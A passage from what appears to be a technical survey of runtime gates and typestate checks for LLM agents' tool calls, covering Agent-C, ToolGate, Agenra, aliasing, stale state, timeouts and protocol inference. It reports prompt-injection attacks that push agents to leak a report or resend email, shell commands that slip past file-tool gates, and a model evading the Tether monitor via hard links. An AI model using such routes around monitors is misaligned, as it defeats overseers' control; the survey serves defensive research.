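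On the ordinary tasks, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per task with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec, 494 with DynaGuard and 333 with no safeguard. Backtracking avoided much of the work that re-prompting repeats. On the shop tasks, the smaller Qwen3-8B generated 359 tokens per model call and completed 42.1% of the tasks with backtracking, compared with 600 tokens and 36.5% with re-prompting. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also write them from the policy.

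### ToolGate checks results as well as calls

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, describe a system that gives every tool a precondition and a postcondition. It keeps a table of named values, each with a type, such as `location = "New York"`. This table is the state, and it contains the user's request and the results that have passed a check. A step works as follows:

1. The model describes what it needs, and ToolGate retrieves ten candidate tools and ranks them.
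2. ToolGate drops any tool whose precondition is false in the current state.
3. It generates arguments for a remaining tool and runs it.
4. If the result satisfies the postcondition, ToolGate updates the state. Otherwise it discards the result and tries the next tool.

In one example, a weather service returns a temperature and a description but no humidity. The postcondition requires all three, so ToolGate discards the result and calls a second service, which supplies them.

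ToolGate checks the postcondition after the tool has run, so the check protects the state but not the outside world. This is harmless with a weather service. But if a payment tool moved the money and then returned a malformed receipt, ToolGate would discard the receipt and could pay again with another tool.

ToolGate isn't well suited to the rule about Ana and Ben either. Liu and colleagues define a precondition as a test of the state alone, and their algorithm runs this test before generating the arguments. The precondition can therefore require that someone has logged in, but it can't compare that person with the owner of the order in the call. A developer would have to put the chosen order and its owner into the state first.

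The main tests measured task success. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, ToolGate with GPT-5.2 completed 45.5% of the 33 code repository management tasks and 90.0% of the 40 financial analysis tasks. The best competing method, ToolChain*, completed 39.4% and 85.0%, or two fewer tasks in each group.

Removing parts of ToolGate made a larger difference. Across three groups of MCP-Universe tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged

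| Version of ToolGate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |

ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on this benchmark. The most common reasons were made-up values (8.4%), empty results (6.3%) and badly formatted calls (5.1%). Calls made before a required step accounted for only 4.1%. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from catching bad data, especially cases where a tool reports success but returns nothing useful.

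Liu and colleagues also sketch a proof that the state remains consistent throughout a run. It assumes that every tool's contract is correct.

### Agenra spends permission before the tool runs

Some rules limit how often an agent may do something. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such rules, with a gate written in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. In the paper's main example, an agent may send Alice one email containing the public part of a private report. The agent has to look up Alice's address, and an attacker may try to make it send the full report, use another address or send the email twice.

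The policy reserves a slot for the address and specifies how to fill it:

```
resolve target: Lookup() -> destination
```

Only the designated lookup can fill the slot, so an address planted in a document has no effect. If a later lookup returns a different address, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task. A later lookup that returns the same address leaves the slot unchanged.

When the agent calls `Send`, the gate checks that

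- the text came from `Sanitize`, the tool that removes the private fields;
- the recipient matches the address in the slot;
- the user's permissions and the application's permissions both have a send left;
- a reviewer has approved this exact call, if the application requires approval.

It then deducts one send from both lists of permissions and uses up the approval before the mail tool runs. If the tool fails, the sends and the approval are not restored, because a mail server can send a message and then time out, and restoring them would let the agent send it again. As a result, a harmless failure can leave the agent without permission to finish its task.

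An approval covers one particular text. The agent needs a new approval if it edits the text, or if it runs `Sanitize` again and gets an identical copy. Concordat's keyword test was much less strict.

Shivakumar and colleagues proved in Lean that the running gate has several of these properties, including that it uses up an approval before it releases the call. They proved that every call that needs an approval uses up an unused one for exactly that call, and that no approval releases two calls, even if a tool fails. The proof assumes that the gate handles one call at a time. It does not cover the Python code that translates policies and runs the tools, or the behaviour of the tools.

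### When more permission breaks a task

Limited permissions have a side effect that ordinary state machines don't have. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and the gate always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. Now a developer extends the permission for B to cover either A or B:

| Call | Original permissions: B, then A | Extended permissions: A or B, then A |
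|---|---|---|
| delete A | uses the permission for A | uses the permission for A or B |
| delete B | uses the permission for B | refused |

The extension has broken a task that used to work, and it also lets the agent delete A twice. Choosing permissions more cleverly can't always help, because the gate has to choose before later calls arrive. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a first call about A uses up one of them, and the next call, about B or C, may need that one.

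Agenra checks whether a policy change makes a previously legal sequence of calls illegal, and separately whether the new policy allows something forbidden. For the first check, Lean checks a proof that the new permissions allow every call the old ones allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test this. The checker approved all 21 that kept every legal sequence and none of the 30 that didn't. It also approved a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, which had raised its free quota from five messages to ten. That approval is limited in scope because Dyad refunds failed messages, which Agenra doesn't do.

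This checker can approve an unsafe change. For example, raising the report task's limit from one send to two keeps every legal sequence but also allows a second email. When the checker can't approve a change, Agenra can search all sequences up to a given length, but the search time grows quickly with that length. For the report task, the search took 0.8 seconds for up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight.

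The trials with models give less evidence of Agenra's advantages. With no gate, attacks made a Qwen model send the full report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a short guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand. The attacks also stopped most of the useful work, with Qwen completing 5 of 20 tasks and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a gate. In tests with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate.

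These trials also used a policy that didn't yet require an email's text to come from `Sanitize`. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the recorded calls, that policy allowed five emails whose text came from another tool, while their handwritten guard allowed none. They then added the requirement, but it doesn't control what goes into `Sanitize`, so an attacker's text still passes the check if the agent runs it through that tool first.

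### What each system can express

The table compares the systems on six rules, assuming that Agent-C has no state query written specially for the rule.

| Rule | Agent-C | ToolGate | Agenra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may see only their own orders, however many there are | yes, with `order_belongs_to` | no, since preconditions don't see arguments | only for a number of orders fixed in advance |
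| The agent must close every file it opens | yes, but the run may end with `End_error` | no | no |
| Discard a weather report that has no humidity | no | yes | no |
| Send at most three emails, counting failed attempts | no | no, since failed calls don't change the state | yes |
| Each approval allows one call | no | no, if the call can fail | yes |
| Someone must review a report after its latest edit and before the agent sends it | no | yes | yes |

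Agent-C can't enforce a limit of three emails because each of its predicates relates at most two calls. It can ban a second email with "not `Seq`", but it can't distinguish a third from a fourth. For the same reason, a single confirmation satisfies `Before` for any number of later calls. Agenra can count, but its slots and permissions are fixed for each task, so an agent that serves customers not known in advance needs either a new policy for each customer or a language like Agent-C's.

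## When the recorded state and the real state differ

The proof that a gate blocks every illegal call assumes that the gate's recorded state matches the real state of the tools. Static checkers rely on the same assumption. The two states can differ when a program closes a file through a second reference, when another client changes the resource, when a call's outcome never arrives, or when the agent reaches the resource by a route the checker doesn't cover.

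### Two references to one file

```python
f = open_file("report.txt")
g = f
g.close()
f.write("done")
```

The second line copies the reference, not the file, so `f` and `g` are aliases for the same file. A checker that keeps one state per variable marks `g` as *closed* after the third line but leaves `f` as *open*, so it accepts the write.

NIL avoided this problem by having no pointers that a programmer could copy. In *API Protocol Compliance in Object-Oriented Software*, Bierhoff (2009) explains why a checker that examines one method at a time has trouble when pointers can be copied. Any method the program calls might hold another reference to an object and change it. To be safe, the checker would have to discard the recorded state of every object after every call, and would then reject many correct programs.

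Bierhoff and Aldrich (2007), in *Modular typestate checking of aliased objects*, proposed access permissions as a solution. A permission states what one reference may do to an object and what all other references may do:

| Permission | This reference | Other references | What the checker can remember across other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| unique | reads and writes | none exist | the exact state |
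| full | reads and writes | read only | the exact state |
| immutable | reads only | read only | the exact state |
| share | reads and writes | read and write | only a guaranteed state |
| pure | reads only | read and write | only a guaranteed state |

A program can't copy a permission, but it can split one when it creates an alias and merge the parts when the alias disappears. The checker keeps track with fractions:

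```
full  →  ½ share + ½ share  →  full
```

The program gets the full permission back only when the parts add up to the whole, which shows that no other writer is left.

A permission can include a guaranteed state, shown in the last column of the table, which is a promise that the object will not leave that state, whatever happens through other references. Bierhoff's main example is a database connection with several result sets, the objects a program uses to read the rows of an answer. A result set stops working when its connection closes, so each one holds a permission that guarantees the connection stays *open*. The program can close the connection only after it has recovered those permissions. According to Bierhoff, no earlier automated checker that worked method by method could readily express this common pattern.

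Bierhoff built the idea into Plural, a checker for Java. Plural needed about two annotations per method to describe a library's protocol, and about one per method in programs that used the library. It gave fewer than one false alarm per 100 lines and took about a tenth of a second to check each method. But nobody maintains Plural now, and Mota and colleagues had to install it in a 2012 version of the Eclipse programming environment.

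Permissions also help determine which operations can run at the same time. Olarte, Pimentel and Rueda (2018), in *A Concurrent Constraint Programming Interpretation of Access Permissions*, discuss a program that sorts a collection, prints it, computes statistics on it and removes duplicates. Sorting and removing duplicates need a unique permission, while printing and computing statistics need only immutable ones. After sorting, the program can therefore split its permission, print and compute statistics at the same time, and merge the parts before removing duplicates. A scaffold could use similar labels to decide which tool calls in one reply may run together.

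### Borrowing and whole-program checks

Programs often need an alias only briefly. Borrowing, familiar from Rust, lets a function use a resource for a time while the caller remains responsible for cleaning up. When a program lends a file to a helper in the type system of Saffrich and colleagues, the helper must finish with its handle before the owner can use the file again. Both handles refer to the same file, but the owner can't close it in the middle of the helper's work. (TACIT's scoped capabilities set a similar limit, since access ends with a block of code.)

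Papaya, the Scala checker, instead allows any aliasing and examines the whole program. In the bank-account example of Jakobsen and colleagues, a salary manager and a data store hold references to the same account. The manager's `addSalary` method calls `setMoney` and `applyInterest`, and the data store's `store` method calls `getMoney`. Papaya keeps one protocol state for the account, which both references share. When the main program calls `addSalary`, Papaya checks the method's body using the current states of all objects, then continues with the resulting states. It accepts `addSalary` followed by `store` but rejects the opposite order, although neither class contains a mistake on its own.

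As a result, Papaya can't check a class separately from the program that uses it, and it rechecks a method's body for each call. If a method calls itself, Papaya requires every object to be in the same state as at the first call, because otherwise the check might never end.

*Effective Typestate Verification in the Presence of Aliasing* describes a whole-program checker for Java that scaled to hundreds of thousands of lines by running fast checks first and using slower, more precise ones only on the cases left unresolved. It proved that 93% of the points where a program might break a protocol were correct. The rest could be errors or false alarms, so a programmer would have to look at them.

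### Why some order rules are harder to check than others

The difficulty of a static check depends on the rule as well as the aliasing. In *Typestate Verification*, Field, Goyal and colleagues (2004) compared the rule "never read a file after closing it" with "never read a file before opening it". They considered simple programs, in which variables refer to files but files don't refer to other files, and assumed that a program can take every branch.

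A checker can decide the rule about closing exactly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's length (polynomial time). The rule about opening is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists expect that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems.

Two lines of code show where the difference comes from:

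```
p1.close();  p2.close();  ...  pk.close();  q.read();
p1.open();   p2.open();   ...  pk.open();   q.read();
```

The first line goes wrong if `q` is the same file as any of `p1` through `pk`. The checker can check these *k* possibilities separately, each involving two variables. With *v* variables and a program of length *n*, it needs about *v*²*n* steps.

The second line goes wrong only if `q` differs from `p1`, `p2` and all the others in the same run. Checking `q` against each variable separately isn't enough, because `q` might differ from `p1` on one path and from `p2` on another. The checker may have to track how all the variables relate to one another.

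Field and colleagues' results, together with earlier ones they cite, are as follows:

| Aliasing | Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| none | any finite protocol | polynomial |
| variables only | no read after close | polynomial |
| variables only, no loops | no read before open | NP-complete |
| variables only, with loops | no read before open | PSPACE-complete |
| at most *k* variables per file | any finite protocol | about *n*^(*k*+1) steps |
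| linked structures of any size | typestate checking in general | undecidable |

If the rule also forbids opening a file twice and the program has no loops, the checker can again run in polynomial time by counting paths. For each `open`, it counts the paths to the `read` on which that `open` opened the file `q` now refers to, then adds up the counts. This counts each path at most once because no path opens the same file twice. If the total is smaller than the number of paths to the `read`, some path reads an unopened file.

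A gate avoids these difficulties because it follows one actual run. It can enforce either rule with a single lookup if it can determine which file a handle refers to.

### Handles that anyone can copy

In the Rust version of the transaction protocol, the compiler rejects any use of a handle after `commit` has consumed it. But an agent's handle is text, such as `tx_81`, which the model can copy into a later call, a note or a message to another agent. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that work at the same time, describes an agent's context, the text the model works from, as a record that each step only adds to. A value the agent has read therefore stays in the context after the real value has changed, and a handle stays there after its transaction has ended.

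Types in the scaffold can't prevent this copying, so the tool's server has to enforce uniqueness. One way is to return a new handle after every operation and accept only the latest:

| Call | Server's response | Valid handle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: `begin()` | returns `tx_81_k` | `tx_81_k` |
| Agent A: `update(tx_81_k, …)` | runs it and returns `tx_81_r` | `tx_81_r` |
| Agent B: `update(tx_81_k, …)` | refuses it as out of date | `tx_81_r` |
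| Agent A: `commit(tx_81_r)` | runs it and returns no handle | none |

Each handle works only once, as in Rust, but the server checks this at run time. A real server would use long random endings that nobody could guess. Agent A could still pass its newest handle to agent B, which could then take over the transaction. To tie the transaction to one agent, the scaffold can add a secret credential to each call. The server checks the credential, and the model never reads it.

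Single-use handles have drawbacks. If a model puts two updates in one reply, both contain the same handle and the server refuses the second, unless the scaffold fills in the handles itself. If the server's response with the new handle gets lost, the agent can't continue.

The opposite mistake is to treat two names for one resource as two resources. A gate that keeps a state machine for each name would have separate machines for `report.txt` and `./report.txt`. After the agent closed the file under one name, the gate would still allow writes under the other. Before looking up a file's state, the server has to translate the name into something that identifies the file itself, such as the number the operating system assigns to it.

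Aliases are common when several agents share data. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating such agents, reports that three widely used frameworks, LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, do not track which agent has the right to change shared state, and detect conflicts only afterwards, if at all. A server could fill this gap by checking access permissions at run time. For example, it could give several agents read-only handles to a record and keep the record open until every agent has returned its handle. But an agent may stop without returning its handle, so this guarantee needs a time limit.

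### Changes made by someone else

A login can expire while the model is writing its next call. No tool call causes this change, so the gate still has the service as *authenticated* and allows a query. The protocol needs a row for what happens next:

| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| authenticated | query (answered) | authenticated |
| authenticated | query (login expired) | unauthenticated |

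The out-of-date record is harmless here because the service checks the login as part of the query. If the service refuses the query, the gate corrects its record.

An out-of-date recorded state is more dangerous when the check and the action that depends on it are separate operations. Suppose an agent reads that a customer's record is open for changes. While the model is composing an update, a clerk closes the record, but the tool still applies the update. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A gate that queries the state just before each call, as Agent-C does, shortens the gap between check and use but doesn't eliminate it.

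Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of tasks with a risky plan from 55 to 53.
- A monitor with a state machine of risky tool pairs detected 14% of the risky plans. It used only the tools' descriptions and not the user's request.
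- Merging two risky calls into one tool cut the average time between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of runs with the problem fell from 12% to 8%. The merged tool removes the model's processing time, but another program can still act in the remaining 0.07 seconds.

To close the gap, the server has to make the check and the change in one indivisible step. Many systems offer this in the form of a conditional write:

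```
set the email of customer 4711, only if the record is at version 7
```

The server increases the version number with every change, so it refuses the write if another client has changed the record in the meantime. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) points out that such mechanisms have long existed, for example in HTTP and in Amazon's database DynamoDB, and that the open question for agents is which condition to check. Suppose that a clerk changes the customer's phone number while the agent is preparing to change the email address:

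| Condition for the agent's write | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the database has changed | refused |
| Nothing that the agent read has changed | refused if the agent read the phone number |
| The record is still open | allowed |

The last condition is the protocol's own precondition, so it rejects the fewest updates. But if the update also depends on another fact, the developer has to add that fact to the condition.

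Locks and leases prevent the change instead of detecting it. A lock stops other clients from changing the record until the agent releases the lock. A lease is a lock that expires after a set time.

| | Recheck at the call | Lock | Lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other clients, while the model thinks | can work | have to wait | have to wait until the lease ends |
| If the agent disappears | nothing to clean up | the record stays locked | the record becomes free |
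| Main drawback | the agent may have to redo its work | one slow agent can hold up everyone | the agent may act after the lease has ended |

A lease is like a state guarantee that expires. The server must still check the lease at every call, because it may expire while the model is generating its reply. When conflicts are rare, rechecking the state is usually better than holding a lease, since agents often pause for seconds between calls, or much longer when waiting for a user.

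Within a single step, a web page can change after a browser agent has chosen where to click but before the click happens, so that the same click does something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies this problem. A gate that checks the page only when the model proposes the click would miss the change.

### When a commit gets no answer

Suppose that an agent calls `commit` and the connection times out. The transaction may have ended, or it may still be active. The gate can represent this with a new state, *unknown*, which stands for the set {*active*, *ended*}. A call is safe in *unknown* only if it is legal in every state of the set. Since *ended* allows no further `update`, `commit` or `rollback`, all three are illegal. The protocol therefore needs another call, `status`, which asks the server what happened and changes nothing:

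| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| active | commit (confirmed) | ended |
| active | commit (no answer) | unknown |
| unknown | status (committed or rolled back) | ended |
| unknown | status (still active) | active |
| unknown | status (in progress, or no answer) | unknown |

Reading the customer's record can't replace checking `status`. *RetryBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models recover from timeouts, distinguishes three possibilities: the call failed before it ran, it is still running, or it finished but its effect isn't visible yet. The record may show the old email address in all three cases. Repeating the work completes the task in the first case but duplicates it in the other two.

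The answer "still active" must also mean that the lost `commit` can no longer take effect. Otherwise the agent might update the email address, and the delayed `commit` would save that change before the agent had updated the phone number. The server can prevent this by requiring numbered calls and refusing any `commit` with a lower number than the `status` query.

An idempotency key makes it safe to repeat a call without knowing whether an earlier attempt succeeded. The caller attaches the same key to every attempt, and the service carries out at most one of them. Repeating the `commit` would then be legal in *unknown* as well. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time interval. A scaffold that uses this formula should compute the key once and store it,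 because recomputing it for a retry in the next interval would give a different key and allow a duplicate. If the user wants two identical payments within one interval, both would get the same key and the service would make only one.

If a service doesn't support keys, the scaffold can retry only after checking that the action has not succeeded, which leaves a short time in which a duplicate can still occur. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes an experiment in which code around the tools combined checks, keys and cautious retries. The code reduced duplicates, but was tested with only one model and two tasks. It resolved the uncertainty without telling the model, so a scaffold can handle the *unknown* state correctly even if the model doesn't understand it.

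When the model decides whether to retry, an unjustified retry can still succeed by luck. A benchmark that counts only successful tasks rewards such retries, while counting only duplicates favors an agent that never retries. RetryBench checks whether the information available to the agent justified its choice, and replays the choice in every hidden situation consistent with that information.

The scaffold's clean-up code also has to handle the *unknown* state. If the model runs out of tokens in this state, the scaffold can repeat the `status` query itself. If it gets no answer, it should save the transaction's identifier so that a person or another program can resolve the transaction later. Restarting the task could make every change twice.

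### The shell as a way around the gate

Many agents have a shell tool, which runs any command the model writes. Suppose an agent has closed `report.txt` with the typed file tool and then sends this command:

```
echo "done" >> report.txt
```

When a shell command writes to a file, the gate for the file tool never receives a `write` call. A rule that searches shell commands for the file's name won't solve this, because a command can start a script that contains the name or builds it from parts.

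Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, compare rules about typed tools with rules about shell commands. In their example, an agent may upload a harmless report but must not reveal a sensitive list of servers:

1. It uploads `report.txt`.
2. It copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. It uploads `report.txt` again.

The uploads are identical calls, but the monitor must allow step 1 and refuse step 3. Sistla and colleagues wrote rules for this in Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about past events:

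| Agent's tools | What a rule about the past can match | What gets past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools for copying, writing and uploading | the source and destination of each copy | a copy by way of another file, or an upload after the rule's time limit of 24 hours |
| Shell | the exact text of an earlier command | another command with the same effect, such as `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt` |

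Typed tools clearly help, but they don't solve the whole problem. Dogwood keeps a list of events and no state for each file, so it needs a separate pattern for every chain of copies. With *m* ways to copy a file and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is

```
m + m² + … + mᵏ
```

Three ways to copy and chains of up to four copies give 120 patterns, none of which catches a chain of five. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read `servers.csv`, but it would also block harmless uploads.

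Tether keeps a label for each file and works out from a command's effects how the labels change:

1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds back network requests.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to read, write or connect.
3. It translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
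4. It checks these actions against the policy and updates the labels.
5. If the policy allows everything, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

A copy of `servers.csv` gets the label *sensitive*, and so does a copy of the copy. A single rule against uploading sensitive files therefore covers any chain of copies. System calls don't show exactly which data a program passed on, so Tether assumes that anything a program writes may contain data from anything it read earlier. This makes some labels stricter than necessary.

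Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded coding-agent runs from two benchmarks to compare Tether with Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer.

| Monitor | Attacks stopped, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
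| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. In 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had run a command such as a text search over the whole disk, which opened secret files along with everything else. In most of the other false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file although the task didn't ask for it, so a developer might welcome the interruption.

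The perfect score covers only runs whose effects Tether could trace. Of the other runs that could be replayed, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other would require a monitor to understand content, for example to notice malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Tether can stop or flag many of the rest only by forbidding all background processes and database access. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces, so it may do worse on new tasks.

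In another test, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get past Tether with commands of the kind Tether can trace. Against an early version, 40% of the attacks succeeded. One gap came from hard links, which give a file a second name, so this monitor, too, had failed because of aliasing. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded.

Tether's policies concern where data goes, and none of its 11 actions is `open` or `close`. To enforce the file protocol on shell commands, a developer would have to add these actions and a protocol state for each file.

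For a few important resources, ordinary permissions are simpler. If the shell runs under an account that can't write to `report.txt`, and only the tool's server has the database password, the agent can change these resources only through the typed tools. A coding agent is harder to restrict this way, because its shell commands often have to change the same files as its other tools.

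## Writing, inferring and extending protocols

The proof that a gate lets no illegal call through assumes that the protocol's table expresses the rule the developer meant. The tool's author can write that table by hand, a program can infer it from code or logs, or a language model can translate it from a written policy. Even a correct protocol can become wrong when somebody extends the tool.

### How common protocols are

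Beckman, Kim and Aldrich (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Object Protocols in the Wild*, searched for classes with protocols in four Java programs totaling 1.2 million lines, about a million of them in Java's standard library. A class counted if its objects move among a finite number of states that callers have to know about. An analysis tool called ProtocolFinder looked for methods that test one of the object's own fields and throw an exception depending on the result. It reported 2,920 places. The researchers examined them by hand and found that only 648 enforced a protocol. One false alarm was a method that checked whether an index lay within a list.

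The 648 places were in 221 classes, or 2.2% of the total. Including the parent classes and interfaces whose methods these classes override raised the share to 7.2% of all types. Many more classes use protocols than define them. In a larger set of 16 programs, 13% of classes called at least one method that belonged to a protocol, ranging from 4% to 28% across programs.

Seven kinds of protocol covered 98% of the cases. The last column gives a similar rule for an agent's tools:

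| Kind | Share | When a call fails | Similar rule for tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 28.1% | before the object is set up | no `query` before `authenticate` |
| Deactivation | 25.8% | after the object is shut down | no `write` after `close` |
| Type qualifier | 16.4% | always, for objects created in a certain way | no `update` on a read-only connection |
| Dynamic preparation | 8.0% | without a preparatory call, possibly a new one each time | a new confirmation before every change |
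| Boundary | 7.9% | when nothing is left | no next page after the last one |
| Redundant operation | 7.3% | the second time | no second `begin` for one transaction |
| Domain mode | 4.8% | in the wrong mode | no compression settings while compression is off |

Most of these need only two or three states, so a developer who writes protocols for tools can often start from a template. The table has no completion rules because ProtocolFinder looks for exceptions that a call triggers, and a program that forgets to commit makes no call that could trigger one. The study also left out rules that span several objects, and it could miss classes that fail in undefined ways when a caller breaks the protocol. The true share of types with protocols is therefore probably higher than 7.2%.

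Some classes have a protocol because an object they contain has one. About 13% of the classes in the 16 programs had a field whose type defines a protocol. Beckman and colleagues examined a sample of these classes and found that 17% passed the protocol on to their own callers. A developer whose tool wraps a database connection also has to choose whether to pass the protocol on. The tool can expose `begin` and `commit` to the model, or run a whole transaction in one call.

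A search like ProtocolFinder's could also produce a first draft of a protocol for an existing tool server, since each exception of this kind corresponds to a missing row in the table. But more than three quarters of ProtocolFinder's reports were false alarms, so a person would have to review the draft.

### Documentation arranged by state

Programmers find protocols hard to follow even when the documentation is complete. To find out why, Sunshine, Herbsleb and Aldrich, in *Searching the State Space* (2015), read 5,039 Stack Overflow questions about nine Java classes and selected 28 that concerned protocols. In 23 of these, the programmer had broken a rule. Others wanted a way to test an object's state, or had confused two rules. Several programmers were looking for a transition that did not exist, such as a way to reuse a web connection after disconnecting it.

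They then turned the questions into small programming tasks for six professionals, who had at least three years' experience but had never used these classes. One program inserted a row into a database table, then failed when it tried to move to the next row. The fix was a one-line call to `moveToCurrentRow`, but it took the participants 16 to 49 minutes. All six first read the documentation for `next`, the method that had failed, which did not mention that this call was required. That rule was in the documentation for `moveToInsertRow`, which the program had called four lines earlier.

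Across all the tasks, participants spent 71% of their time on four kinds of question:

- What state is this object in?
- What can I do in this state?
- In which states can I make this call?
- How do I get from this state to that one?

Sunshine, Herbsleb and Aldrich tested a remedy in *Structuring Documentation to Support State Search* (2014). Ordinary Java documentation lists a class's methods alphabetically. Their alternative, Plaiddoc, listed methods separately for each state, gave the state before and after each call, and included a simple diagram of the states. Twenty students, ten with each kind of documentation, answered 21 questions about three Java libraries.

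| | Java's documentation | Plaiddoc |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for the questions about states | 22.4 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Mean time for the other questions | 6.0 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Wrong answers about states, of 160 | 15 | 2 |
| No answer within ten minutes, of 160 | 2 | 7 |

The times exclude one question, which was how to make an impossible transition. All nine timeouts occurred on it. Students with the ordinary documentation tended to give a wrong answer, while those with Plaiddoc kept searching until time ran out. Sunshine and colleagues think Plaiddoc gave them enough information to reject the wrong answers. These students evidently weren't convinced that no right answer existed.

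Both studies were small and neither included language models, but they suggest what a tool's description and error messages should contain. An error message that lists the legal calls answers the second question, but an agent that wants to commit also needs to know which sequence of calls makes `commit` legal, which is the fourth question. A description should also mention transitions that a caller might expect but can't make, such as reopening an ended transaction.

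### Inferring a protocol from a log

Xie's *Software Component Protocol Inference* distinguishes static inference, which starts from code, from dynamic inference, which starts from traces of calls. It covers a dynamic method by Ammons, Bodík and Larus, who in 2002 inferred finite-state machines from runs of C programs and called this specification mining. They assumed that a working program is debugged well enough to use an interface correctly most of the time, and that its frequent call patterns therefore reveal the protocol.

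Suppose a server's log contains ten transactions:

```
6 ×   begin, update, commit
3 ×   begin, update, update, commit
1 ×   begin, update, rollback
```

A very simple miner could use the last call as the state and count what came next:

| Last call | Next call | Times |
|---|---|---|
| none | begin | 10 |
| begin | update | 10 |
| update | commit | 9 |
| update | update | 3 |
| update | rollback | 1 |

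Each row becomes a transition. The resulting machine goes beyond the log by allowing any number of updates in a row, although no logged transaction had more than two. It is also too strict. Every logged transaction had an update directly after `begin`, so the machine allows only an update there, even though that order was merely usual.

A gate that used this machine could do harm. Suppose an agent begins a transaction and then notices that it has the wrong customer. The real protocol allows a `rollback` at once, but the inferred one allows only an `update`, so the agent would have to change the wrong customer's record before it could roll back.

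Rare calls are also a problem. Logs contain mistakes, so a miner may discard transitions that occur only once or twice. In this log that would remove `rollback`, which followed only one of the 13 updates. If the miner keeps every transition, any mistake that the server accepted becomes part of the protocol. No frequency threshold solves this, because programs make some legal calls only in emergencies.

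More logs of successful runs may add missing transitions, but the miner can't tell from them whether a sequence that never occurs is forbidden or just unusual. Refused calls are better evidence. If the log records that the server rejected an `update` after a `commit`, the miner has an example of an illegal trace. A developer can produce such examples by trying the missing sequences on a test copy of the database. The server would accept `begin, rollback`, which would expose the error above.

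However, a test copy reveals only the rules the server enforces. In the simulated shop, only the written policy required an agent to identify the customer before getting an order's details. The database returned the details to an agent that hadn't done so, so a test would have classed that sequence as legal.

People can find such errors more easily by reading short traces than by reading a state machine. A tool with four different calls has 84 possible traces of one to three calls. The real transaction protocol allows seven of them. The inferred one allows only five of those seven, because it forbids `begin, commit` and `begin, rollback`. A program can list the short traces that a draft protocol forbids, or those on which two drafts disagree, and ask the tool's owner about each one.

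Agents' logs are weaker evidence than ordinary programs' logs because agents are not debugged in the sense that Ammons, Bodík and Larus assumed. In SafeActBench, the benchmark with hidden requirements, models often acted before completing the checks, and a miner would treat many of these actions as normal use. Logs may also lack relevant calls. The AgentDojo logs contained no approvals, so a miner could not infer from them that deletions require one.

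### Rules that a model writes

A written policy avoids this problem because it can forbid something that happens all the time. But it has to be translated into a form that a gate can check. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do this for Agent-C. They conclude that the strongest models can translate policies into Agent-C's language, which makes the system much easier to adopt.

Kamath and colleagues' example rules show how easily a translation departs from its source. The shop's policy lets an agent confirm a customer's identity by email address or by name and postcode. The rule for order details mentions only the email lookup, so on its own it would refuse a customer identified by name and postcode. The rule for refunds is too permissive, because it doesn't check that a gift card is already in the customer's account.

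A benchmark would probably reveal the first kind of error, because honest customers would fail to get their orders and task completion would fall. It would reveal the second kind only if some task involved a gift card from outside the account. A high score for obeying the policy therefore means little unless the benchmark also measures how many legitimate tasks the agent completed.

One benchmark also can't show how well the method would work elsewhere. The policies in τ-bench are short, explicit documents written for a fixed set of tools. A real company's rules may be spread over several documents that contradict one another, and a model that translates them has to detect the contradiction and ask about it. τ-bench was also public for more than a year before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, so the model's training data may include the benchmark's policies or other people's versions of the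 rules.

The gate's guarantee is relative to the rules, so using a model to write them doesn't weaken it. People can check the model's rules for mistakes before any customer is affected. A reviewer can read a rule once and test it on short traces, whereas a model that interprets the policy during each conversation can make a new mistake every time.

### When a new version may replace the old one

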